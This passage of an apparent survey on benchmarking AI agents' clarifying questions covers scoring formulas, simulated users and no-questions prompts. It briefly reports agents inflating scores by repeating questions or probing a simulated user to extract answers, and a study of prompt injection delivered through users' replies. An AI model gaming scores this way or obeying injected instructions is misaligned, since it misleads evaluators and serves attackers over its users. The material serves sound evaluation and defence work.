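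The ratio has technical problems too. The gain is a percentage while the number of questions is a total, so the same agent would get half the ratio on a benchmark twice as long. The gain can also be mostly noise. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on the coding tasks, yet its partial-credit score was 7 points higher when it had the question tool.

### Precision, recall and the repeated question

Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines question precision and question recall:

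precision = questions that target a gap / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with four questions would score 89%.

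Agents can still inflate their score by repeating themselves, because a question that targets a gap counts as relevant even if the agent already has the answer. Suppose the agent in the example repeats one of its four good questions 50 times, with small changes in wording. Now 54 of its 100 questions are relevant, so its precision rises to 54% and its Ask-F1 to 64.5%. The user has to deal with twice as many questions, but the agent learns nothing more. An agent that forgot its earlier questions during a long run would benefit in the same way without trying to cheat.

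Ning and colleagues avoid the problem by counting facts instead of relevant questions:

precision = distinct necessary facts obtained / all requests

Under this definition, the 50 repeated questions lower the agent's precision from 8% to 4%. Ask-F1 could use the same definition without any other change.

The two teams also differ on what counts as one question. Suppose an agent asks, "Which team should get the report, and should I use e-mail or chat?" Trinh and colleagues' tool matches a question to at most one gap, so it penalises the combined question by making the agent ask again about the other gap. Ning and colleagues use a language model to split the message into separate requests and score each one, so combining them doesn't affect the score. Neither method rewards combining questions, although many users would prefer one message with two questions to two interruptions.

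### Tasks with nothing to ask about

A complete task has no gaps to resolve, so recall is zero divided by zero. If the agent correctly asks nothing, precision is too, so neither metric can be used to credit the agent for recognising that it has everything it needs.

Ning and colleagues add up the counts across tasks, which solves only part of the problem. About 41% of their tasks contain no detail that only the user knows. On these tasks, a needless question lowers the overall precision, but an agent gets no credit for asking nothing.

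Overall precision also depends on the mix of tasks, so an evaluator could make the same agent look careful or careless by choosing the tasks. Agent B asked 55 questions and 40 of them were necessary, so its precision was 73%. If it asked questions at the same rates on each type of task, its precision would be 100% on a benchmark with only underspecified tasks and about 31% on one with 10 underspecified and 90 complete tasks.

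The false-alarm rate, the share of complete tasks on which an agent asks a question, does not have this problem. B asks on 15 of 60 complete tasks, a rate of 25%, and would have the same rate in any mix of complete and incomplete tasks if its habits stayed the same. A benchmark therefore needs complete tasks, and its results should include both the false-alarm rate and recall.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) reports how often a model asks about the vague IN3 instructions and how often it responds directly to the clear ones. Any question counts, even a useless one, so these rates can't replace recall.

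On their own tasks, Zhao and colleagues also report how often a model asks at least one more question after it has obtained everything it needs. This is another kind of false alarm, in which the agent recognises that information is missing but keeps asking once it has enough.

### Credit for asking early

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) give more credit to agents that find missing details quickly. They deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks. At each turn, the agent must either ask one question or write the code.

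The first measure is borrowed from search engine evaluation, where a good result counts for more near the top of the list. A question at turn *i* that uncovers a new missing detail earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 point at the first turn, 0.63 at the second, 0.50 at the third and 0.43 at the fourth. Irrelevant and repeated questions earn nothing but still take up a turn. The evaluator then divides the total by what the model would have earned in the same number of turns if every question had uncovered a new missing detail until none were left.

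This division can reward a model for asking too few questions. Suppose a task has three gaps. One model asks about the first and then writes its code. It earns 1 point, the most possible in one turn, so its score is a perfect 1.00 even though it missed two gaps. Another model wastes its first question, then fills all three gaps with its next three questions. It scores (0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50), or 0.73. If the evaluator always divided by the highest total for all three gaps, the first model would score 0.47 and the second would still score 0.73.

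The second measure looks at the number of rounds:

score = exp(−(*n* − *K*)² / 2σ²)

Here *n* is the number of rounds the model used and *K* is the ideal number. The width σ is about 0.425*K*, chosen so that a model gets half marks when it is off by half the ideal number. Fang and colleagues include the final round, in which the model writes code, in *K* but describe *n* as the number of rounds with questions. Both need to be counted the same way, because otherwise a model that asks the one necessary question and then writes its code gets only 0.5.

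This measure doesn't depend on what the model asks, so a model gets full marks for asking the right number of pointless questions. The two measures work better together, because a model loses marks on the first for padding its run with pointless questions and on the second for stopping too soon.

Even then, these scores don't measure how well a model does the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest score on the first measure, 0.30, and solved 39.1% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.12 but solved 38.2%. With complete instructions, they solved 50.0% and 48.8%, about 11 percentage points more in each case. Claude may have been better at guessing or remembered the public problems the tasks were based on. A score for questions should therefore appear next to the success rate.

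### Estimating the value of unanswered questions

Those measures need someone to answer the agent. Huang and colleagues wrote their estimate for unanswered questions as a formula:

J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF

J is the actual result of a run, 1 if the agent finished the work and kept to the constraints and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the agent asked at least one clarifying question during the run and 0 if it asked none. F is the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. When C is 1, the score uses F instead of J.

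If an agent asks a question in every run, C is always 1. The term with J then disappears, and the estimate equals F, the agent's full-information score, regardless of what the agent asks.

In the 100-task example, B solves 80% of tasks when it has all the information. The estimate credits it with 80 solved tasks, but it would give the same score to an otherwise identical agent that asked a trivial question on every task. The estimate can also underrate an agent that asks a question, continues without a reply and succeeds anyway, because it replaces the agent's score of 1 on that task with an average that may be lower.

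The estimate changed the ranking of harnesses. Across the underspecified versions, agents in the NullClaw harness succeeded in 19.9% of runs and agents in Codex in 22.2%. After the adjustment, NullClaw was 6.4 points ahead, mainly because agents asked questions far more often there. Whether they would have done better depends on what they asked, which the formula leaves out. An evaluator could check by answering a sample of the questions and letting those runs continue.

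### A price per question

Another approach is to deduct a fixed price for each question:

net score = tasks solved − price × questions asked

Agent A has a net score of 52 whatever the penalty per question. If B gets answers, its net score is 80 minus 55 times the penalty. The two break even at a penalty of 28/55, or about 0.51 of a task per question, and B scores higher below that. If B stopped asking on complete tasks, it would ask only 40 questions and the break-even penalty would rise to 0.70.

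The break-even penalty equals B's gain per question, so the ratio that Pu and colleagues report can be read as the largest penalty per question at which an agent's questions are worthwhile overall. On their tool-use tasks, that penalty was about 0.17 of a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2, counting the questions from all three attempts at each task.

The next table compares the formulas. Agent C asks one question on every task and otherwise does as well as B.

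| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved if a question ends the run | 52 | 36 | 0 |
| Tasks solved if the user answers | 52 | 80 | 80 |
| Question recall | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Question precision | undefined | 73% | 40% |
| Ask-F1 | 0%, by convention | 84% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Net score at a price of 0.1 | 52 | 74.5 | 70 |
| Net score at a price of 0.6 | 52 | 47 | 20 |

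A penalty for each message can also settle cases in which other measures disagree. Ning and colleagues told two agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting a task. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8% and its recall from 25.7% to 85.0%, but its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. It also sent 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24, which is about 7.7 extra messages for each additional success. The change was therefore worthwhile for a user who would accept eight or more interruptions to get one more task done correctly.

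*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 difficult published medical cases into a benchmark. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A visit costs $300 however many questions it includes, and the price of each test comes from a hospital system's price list.

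These prices make questions cheap compared with tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. A system that used o3 to play a panel of doctors, one of them responsible for limiting costs, first asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795. However, further questions in the same visit are free, so the scoring doesn't discourage a system from asking a patient a hundred questions.

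Nori and colleagues report accuracy and cost separately rather than as a single score. One version of the panel got 79.9% of diagnoses right at an average cost of $2,396, and another got 85.5% right at $7,184. The second version therefore cost about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is reasonable depends on the disease and on who is paying, so readers need both figures to decide for themselves.

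The medical benchmark also has the same weakness as a benchmark without complete tasks. None of its patients are healthy, so it can't measure how often a system would order expensive tests for someone with nothing wrong.

### When is a question worth its price?

The penalty for asking a question determines when an agent should ask. In the 100-task example, an answer raises the chance of solving an underspecified task from 10% to 80%, a gain of 0.7 of a task, but doesn't help on a fully specified one. If an agent estimates the probability that a task is underspecified as *u*, the expected gain from asking is 0.7*u*. It should ask when 0.7*u* is greater than the penalty.

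With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the agent should ask whenever it estimates more than a 14% chance of a gap. With a penalty of 0.51, it should ask only when that chance is above 73%. B breaks even at the higher penalty because 73% of its questions found a gap.

The general version of this rule is called the value of information, and decision theorists have used it since the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents as follows:

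1. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected value under those probabilities.
3. For each possible answer to a question, it updates the probabilities and finds the best action again.
4. It averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is.
5. It subtracts the value from step 2. The difference is the value of the information, and the agent asks if this exceeds the cost of the question.

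In the two-teams task, suppose the agent thinks finance is more likely than sales, with probability *p*. Sending the report to the right team is worth 1, and sending it to the wrong one does harm *h*, so its value is −*h*. Guessing finance is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*h* on average. With the answer, the agent gets the full 1. The gain from asking is the difference, which simplifies to:

(1 − *p*)(1 + *h*)

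A question is worth the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the total harm a wrong guess would do, including the failed task. If the agent is 90% sure and a mistake does no harm beyond the failed task, the question is worth 0.1 of a task. If the report is confidential and sending it to the wrong team does further harm equal to failing 20 tasks, the question is worth 2.1 tasks.

The expected harm of acting without asking is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Uncertainty therefore matters most when a mistake would be very harmful, as *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts for clarifying questions in general. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will ask too often about trivial choices and too rarely about dangerous ones.

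The rule also excludes questions whose answers would make no difference. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. Questions about the lookalike facts in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks are an example.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these probabilities and values in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question.

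But the method works only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty. If the agent never considers that the report might be meant for sales, it sets *p* to 1 and calculates that asking has no value. It then follows the rule and still sends the report to the wrong people. The experiments on asking suggest that this kind of failure is common.

### Different users, different actions

A penalty per question, measured in tasks, reflects how much an interruption burdens the user relative to a failure. Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of the user's time. If fixing a wrong guess takes four minutes, the penalty is 0.5 of a task, and agents A and B score almost the same. If fixing it takes 200 minutes, the penalty is 0.01 and B scores much higher.

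How much a question burdens the user depends on their situation. Answering is little trouble for someone waiting at the screen, but it may seriously disrupt a surgeon in the middle of an operation. Agents can adapt to this to some extent. In the experiment with different descriptions of the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 times per run when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 times when it could easily infer the detail and the user was very busy. A benchmark that deducts the same amount for every question would penalize some of this sensible variation.

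How much harm a failure does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file, and some have an exact inverse, such as renaming one. Others can be made up for only with some loss, as when an airline charges a fee to reinstate a booking. The last class, which includes leaking a secret, has no remedy. In the last two classes, the agent can't undo the loss afterward, so it can only avoid it before acting.

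This is a reason to penalize questions less, relative to failures, before an irreversible step. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a filter for agents' actions that works similarly, with five classes of reversibility. By default, it asks for the user's approval before any action in the three classes that are hardest to undo. But its designers warn that even an action with a remedy can do serious harm before anyone applies the remedy. Scoring should therefore account for both reversibility and severity.

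In a study reported in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students using a general-purpose agent wanted to confirm an action that was irreversible and visible to other people. However, the task presented as having the highest stakes scored much like the low-stakes ones. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

An evaluator could set a separate penalty for each class of action, but this would complicate the benchmark and cause more arguments about which class an action belongs to. Publishing the number of questions for each type of task is simpler, because readers can then apply their own penalties.

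### Agents learn what the score rewards

The choice of formula matters even more when developers use it for training. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward based on Ask-F1 rather than Ask-F1 itself, because a single number at the end of a run gives a model little indication of which questions were good.

Instead, the model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier successful question. At the end of the run, it also earned points equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. The deduction for repeats closes the loophole in Ask-F1. An agent that resolved four of five gaps with 50 questions would score −2.6, which is lower than the 0 it would get for asking nothing. If it resolved the same four gaps with four questions, it would score 2.0.

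On a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while one that doesn't loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking, on average, if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. Trinh and colleagues deliberately made the bonus larger than the deduction so that the model would try out different questions.

Training raised the combined measure that Elfeki and colleagues report, and both precision and recall improved on tasks the model had not seen. The model also solved more tasks, even though the reward didn't include solving them. That makes sense on this benchmark, because its designers made sure that an agent can rarely pass without finding every gap. On ordinary requests, where many gaps are harmless, the same training might produce an agent that asks about all of them. The benchmark has no complete tasks, so it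 can't be used to tell whether the trained model raises more false alarms.

During training, Zhao and colleagues give a model 0.8 points for a message that asks about some of the missing details and 1.0 for one that asks about all of them. They deduct 0.8 for a question that targets none and 2.0 for answering too early. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a training reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This reward improved task success with very few extra interactions. But if an agent was equally unsure about a chart's colour and about who should receive a confidential report, a reward based only on reducing uncertainty would value a question about either one equally.

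Zhao and colleagues give the most points for covering everything in one message, so their reward encourages a model to combine its questions. Trinh and colleagues' tool resolves at most one gap per question. An agent trained with the first reward and tested with the second tool could lose marks for combining questions as it was trained to do.

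## Who should answer, and what may the answer contain?

An agent's score for asking questions depends partly on who answers them. The agent can fail after asking a good question because the reply is wrong or vague, or pass after asking a poor one because the simulated user reveals more than the agent asked for.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured this effect on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent solved 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. On a leaderboard, that nine-point gap would look like a real difference between two agents.

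### Three ways to answer

For Trinh and colleagues' question tool, annotators write an entry for each gap before the test. Each entry describes the gap and gives the exact missing fact and several ways an agent might ask for it. During the test, the language model Llama 3.3 70B compares each of the agent's questions with these entries, and the tool returns either a stored fact or "irrelevant question".

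The language model only does the matching, so it can't invent or embellish an answer. It is also a fixed version with public weights, so agents evaluated next year will be tested with the same model.

Compared with human labels, the matching had a precision of 97%, so nearly all the questions it accepted were relevant, and a recall of 91%, so it rejected 9% of the relevant ones. If those errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps gets all four facts only about 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the reply "irrelevant question" gives it no reason to. Trinh and colleagues say they set a higher target for precision because rejecting valid questions would undermine the benchmark, but that is a reason to prioritize recall. When recall on a task was below 80%, they did add new phrasings until it passed 85%.

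Pu and colleagues use a simulated user that writes its own replies. The language model behind it, GPT-4.1 by default, compares the complete task with the shortened version the agent received and supplies the exact value that is missing. It leaves questions about anything other than the removed details to the agent's judgement.

The same team wrote a different prompt for the simulated user in their tool-use tasks. This user knows only what is in the complete task and must not guess or explain how to do the work. If the agent asks for two details and the task contains only one, the user gives that one and says something like "I can't remember" for the other. The two refusals could affect an agent differently. "Use your judgement" lets the agent choose, while "I can't remember" suggests that a right answer exists, so a cautious agent might stop there.

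The freest design has a simulated user hold a conversation in character. In *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 plays a traveller planning a trip. Before each turn, a program updates the traveller's instructions on what to reveal next and whether to comment on the agent's proposal. The 108 personas differ in how soon they reveal their requirements, how much they chat, how closely they check the agent's suggestions and how readily they trust them. *MultiVerse* (2026) instead makes its users "lazy, passive" by default and tells them to prefer silence when it is unclear whether to correct the agent, so they will often leave its mistakes uncorrected.

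This freedom leads to errors. Human reviewers checked 198 of the simulated travellers' replies and found that 6.1% contained invented facts and 4.0% failed to reveal information properly. If each reply independently has a 6.1% chance of containing an invented fact, about 27% of conversations with five replies contain at least one. An agent in such a conversation could fail the task even though it did exactly what the user said.

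The table shows how the designs would probably handle three questions about the task "Send the report to the team", if the team is the only planted gap.

| The agent asks | Matching tool | User who knows the removed text | User in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which team?" | "Finance" | "Finance" | "Finance", perhaps with some chat |
| "Is there anything else I should know?" | "Irrelevant question" | May name the team | Depends on the persona |
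| "Should the subject line be formal?" | "Irrelevant question" | "Use your judgement" | May invent a preference |

Evaluators can also combine these designs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes answers from background information but must give the fixed reply "That is irrelevant" when the information doesn't contain the answer.

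### How do people answer?

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer, so that they could compare simulated customers with people. They grouped tasks into six difficulty levels by how many times GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks from each level. GPT-4o's average with the simulated customer on these 18 tasks was therefore 50%. With American participants it succeeded 45.2% of the time.

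The averages are close, but the results for individual levels are not. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs (60%). Chance probably explains part of the first gap, since an agent that solves a task one time in five will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the second gap, because the agent averaged 68% over all the retail tasks. If anything, its success rate on the tasks where it scored 60% should have risen slightly on another try.

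The simulated customer was also a better stand-in for some people than for others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not have revealed these differences.

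The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human participants. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. The human participants were acting out written instructions and may have skipped requirements that a real customer would care about, so the study probably exaggerates how often customers cause failures.

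In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, of 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. They scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people in conversation, task results and ratings of the agent. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so an evaluator can't rely on a newer model to simulate people better.

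Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users were too cooperative and gave complete information too early, which made agents succeed more often than they did with human users. Early disclosure is especially damaging in a test of whether agents ask questions, because an agent has little left to ask if the customer's first message includes the order number, the reason for the return and the preferred refund.

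### Calibrating a simulated user

Tang and colleagues used recordings of people to make the simulated operator in their planning tasks more realistic. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions across 22 tasks and wrote 321 replies. These participants weren't experts in routing or staffing, so the researchers gave them the hidden facts, a check of each plan and an optional helper that pointed to the fact a question was about.

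When an agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. Only 7% of replies from a simulated operator with a single ordinary prompt did the same. Such an operator lets an agent repair its plan without asking anything.

Compared with people, the ordinary simulated operator seems to have helped the agent less before its first plan and more after it. The first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of runs with the simulated operator and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%.

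The researchers then built a calibrated operator, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program decides how to behave, using the rates at which participants did each thing. It chooses whether to accept, reject, hint at or correct a plan, how many facts to give at most and how long the reply should be.
2. A language model selects the facts that the agent's message literally asks about.
3. A second call to the model writes the reply at the chosen length, with real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

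The operator's replies can be as terse as a person's, but if the agent names an object whose details have changed, the operator must state the change with the exact numbers.

| | People | Ordinary simulated operator | Calibrated operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts given per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
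| Wrong or invented answers | – | 0% | 1.1% |
| Final plan workable | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |

To check whether an agent could get everything it needed from the calibrated operator, the researchers had a script ask about every hidden fact. The script reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. On the other task, the operator mentioned a football match but didn't say that the person couldn't attend because of it.

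Across 11 measures of how people reply, the calibrated operator was about twice as close to people as the ordinary one. But that comparison included the replies used for calibration, and the team had tried several versions against the same measures, so the calibrated operator may look less realistic with new participants. It also didn't make the test consistently harder. In one run of 24 tasks, the agent's final plan was optimal 20 times with the calibrated operator and 17 times with the ordinary one, but it was unworkable 4 times with the calibrated operator and 3 times with the ordinary one.

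Scripted replies are suitable for ranking agents, but an evaluator who wants to predict how an agent will work with people needs something closer to the calibrated operator, as well as recordings of the kind of people the agent will serve.

### When an answer becomes a hint

A simulated user given too much information can easily do part of the agent's work by mistake, and some are designed to do so. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), the simulated user receives an analysis of the intended workflow and must guide the agent until it has carried out that workflow correctly, so a pass shows what the agent can do with guidance.

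Confirming a guess can have the same effect. If the agent asks "Finance?" and the user replies "yes", the agent has learned what the user wanted, which is harmless. But if it asks "Is $4,310 the right total?" and a simulated user with the answer key replies "no", the user has graded the agent's work, and the agent can try again. With ten yes-or-no answers, it could pick out one number from a thousand without doing the calculation. Rejecting a plan also reveals information, which is why Tang and colleagues score the first plan separately from the revisions.

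Even a refusal can help the agent, because when the matching tool returns "irrelevant question", the agent learns that the detail it asked about probably isn't one of the planted gaps. It could ask about every choice it faces just to find out which ones the test depends on. Trinh and colleagues discourage this by lowering the agent's precision when it asks extra questions, but a benchmark that leaves those questions unscored does not.

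The simplest defence is to withhold the solution from whoever answers. Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the complete instructions but doesn't need the answer key. Another defence is to classify the question before answering it. In *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark of database questions, the simulated user labels each clarifying question as relevant, technical or irrelevant, then gives the kind of answer assigned to that label. Two reviewers audited 220 of the simulated user's turns and found that it rarely revealed hidden knowledge that the question hadn't asked about.

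### What programming contests do

Judges at programming contests also have to clarify a problem without helping anyone solve it. In regional rounds of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team that finds a problem statement ambiguous can send the judges a clarification request. According to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), the judges investigate but may refuse to answer if they think the statement is clear enough.

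Programming contests strictly limit what judges may answer. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2024) for the North America Championship rule out answers about algorithms or test data. The *Judging Notes* (2024) for the World Finals tell teams that judges have issued very few clarifications in the past, and only for ambiguities. A guide for a Japanese regional contest, *how to use the system*, gives "Is input X always positive?" as a proper request. It rules out "How do I solve this?" as a request for a hint and "Why is my code getting a Wrong Answer?" as a request for debugging help.

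When the judges agree that a statement is ambiguous, they usually send a clarification to everyone, so the team that asked gains no information that its rivals lack. ICPC's *Contest Rules* for a regional contest provide for broadcasting it, and Czech Technical University's *General rules* require judges to send it to all contestants. The Japanese guide is less strict and lets judges answer one team only.

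In 2020, the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) chose from five fixed replies to contestants' questions: "yes", "no", "answered in task description", "invalid question" and "no comment". It could add an explanation if necessary. "No comment" meant that the contestant had asked for something the committee couldn't reveal. These replies are more informative than "irrelevant question" because they distinguish a badly phrased question, which the contestant should rephrase, from one that the task description already answers.

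Evaluators of agents can adopt most of this, but they can't send a correction to agents that have already finished their runs. If an agent's question exposes a gap in a supposedly complete task, the fair equivalent is to correct the instructions and rerun every agent on that task. Telling every agent about a planted gap would invalidate the test, which is meant to show which agents notice it.

### What to say when nothing is missing

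If a task is complete, there is no missing fact to supply, but the agent still needs some reply. The obvious choices all have drawbacks:

| Reply | Drawback |
|---|---|
| None | The agent may wait until its time runs out |
| "Irrelevant question" | Suggests that the detail doesn't matter, which may be false |
| "I can't remember" | Suggests that the agent lacks something it needs |
| "The instructions cover this" | Tells the agent where to look, and is false if the evaluator overlooked a gap |

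A neutral reply should avoid all four. It has to make clear that waiting or asking again won't help, leave the decision to the agent, and add nothing about the task. "No further information is available; use your judgement" does this. The evaluator can give this reply to any question, so nobody has to classify the questions and every agent gets the same treatment.

The reply should say that no further information is available from the user, because an agent told only that "no further information is available" might stop searching its files. It should also say that it grants no new permission, since an agent that has asked whether it may delete some records could take "use your judgement" as consent. In a benchmark that mixes complete and underspecified tasks, irrelevant questions should get this same reply on both, so that the wording doesn't reveal which kind of task the agent has.

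By default, UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, sends an automatic "best judgement" message that returns the decision to the agent but doesn't say that nobody has more information, so the agent could reasonably ask again. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* describes the same kind of automatic prompt in safety tests of agents.

A test builder can easily fix this by replacing the default message with any text or by writing a function that chooses the message based on what the model wrote. A builder who turns off the submit tool needs such a function anyway to keep a question from ending the run. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* also lists tools that let a model ask a user questions.

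### Should the agent trust the reply?

Even an honest user's reply can carry instructions from someone else. The user may have copied them from a document while looking for the answer, or the software that passes messages between user and agent may have added them. *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026) describes a test of this risk by the AI company Scale. Scale ran 728 scenarios twice, once with complete instructions and once with a detail removed so that the agent had to ask.

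For several models, attacks succeeded about ten times as often when the agent had to ask. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted them whether or not it had to ask, so asking doesn't have to make an agent more vulnerable. Filtering suspicious content helped but didn't solve the problem. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut the attack success rate from 24.3% to 12.3%. A filter can't simply discard a suspicious reply, because the reply may also contain the fact the agent needs.

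Siegel also warns that an agent can complete the user's task correctly while carrying out the attacker's instruction. A grader that checks only the task would give it full marks. An agent should therefore get credit for asking only if it uses the fact it asked for and doesn't obey unrelated instructions in the same message. A simulated user who is always honest can't test this, but an evaluator can add such an instruction to some replies and check that the agent ignores it.

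A cautious agent may also ask a question to confirm a surprising reply before it does something irreversible. Under a formula that counts only new facts, that question lowers the agent's precision, so an evaluator who wants such caution should exempt confirming questions from the count.

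## What does an instruction not to ask do to behaviour and scores?

A no-questions instruction is prompt text that tells an agent not to ask questions, or that nobody will answer them. It can stop the agent from asking even when someone is ready to answer. AI companies offer such text to developers who build products, and evaluators or submitters can add it to benchmark prompts. It can raise or lower a score, depending mainly on whether anyone would have answered.

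### What AI companies advise

OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-5 gave developers a passage they could use to instruct the model to choose an assumption, act on it and document it, instead of asking the human to clarify.

The advice for GPT-5.5 is less absolute. Under sample text from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which Willison (2026) linked to in April, the model should still favour progress over stopping, but it may ask when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. OpenAI also advises developers to keep words such as "never" for rules that must always hold, such as safety rules, and to write decision rules for matters of judgement, including when to ask. For coding agents, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends stating when to continue and when to ask for help.

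OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that the newer model GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For unsupervised work, the suggested prompt lets the model stop for clarification only if the scope changes significantly, it is concretely blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. Otherwise, it should make reversible assumptions and state them. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer.

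Anthropic suggested similar exceptions for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has stronger text for long unattended jobs, telling the model that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task" and that asking for permission will block the work. Anthropic reports that much of the effect comes from the opening, which tells the model that the user isn't watching. It also warns that the text can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

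A statement that the user can't answer differs from a rule against asking because the statement can be false. If a developer copies it into a product where the user is at the screen, the agent will withhold questions that the user could have answered. The text still lets the agent end its turn if it is blocked on input that only the user can provide.

Suppose an agent with this prompt has to "send the report to the team" and finds two teams, one of them finance. It needs the user's input but, given the prompt, expects no answer. In a companion passage, Anthropic suggests that the agent first finish everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then state an assumption or, if a wrong guess would be unsafe, end its turn with the question. The agent might therefore prepare the report and end by asking which team should get it. The user would return to find most of the work done, but a grader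 that checks only whether finance received the report would fail the run.

Developers can prompt the same model to be more or less willing to act on a vague request, and Anthropic doesn't recommend one level for every product. Its *Prompting best practices* includes one sample prompt to make Claude infer the most useful action and proceed when the intent is unclear, and another to make it stick to research and recommendations until the user explicitly requests changes.

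### What benchmark prompts tell agents

The canned reply in OpenHands' guide forbids the agent from ever asking for human help. An evaluator can also discourage questions through a setting. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 families of tasks in running software systems, with 32 versions of the instructions for each. Every run used full autonomous execution mode, so the experiment can't isolate how that mode affects how often agents ask questions.

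Benchmarks designed to study clarification often encourage questions rather than forbid them. In *ClarEval* (2026), the prompt tells a coding assistant to ask questions if the instruction is ambiguous or lacks critical details. Ning and colleagues told their phone agents to ask rather than guess when they couldn't determine an important detail from the activity log. Pu and colleagues went further, warning in the prompt that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers.

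A ban therefore did not cause the low rates of asking in those last two benchmarks. Kimi K3 obtained only 16% of the facts it needed from the user on the phone tasks, although it had been prompted to ask. Forbidding questions could have hurt its results only a little, but could do much more harm to the results of an agent that asks often and well.

### A user too busy to disturb

Pu and colleagues came closest to testing a no-questions instruction in their experiment with different descriptions of the user. For each description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 underspecified tool-use tasks three times. The descriptions were notes added to the usual prompt:

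- The user is in a live session, waiting to answer, and the agent must not guess.
- The user is working on other tasks but is available, and the agent should ask if it lacks necessary information.
- The user is very busy and "should not be disturbed". The agent may interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and should make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

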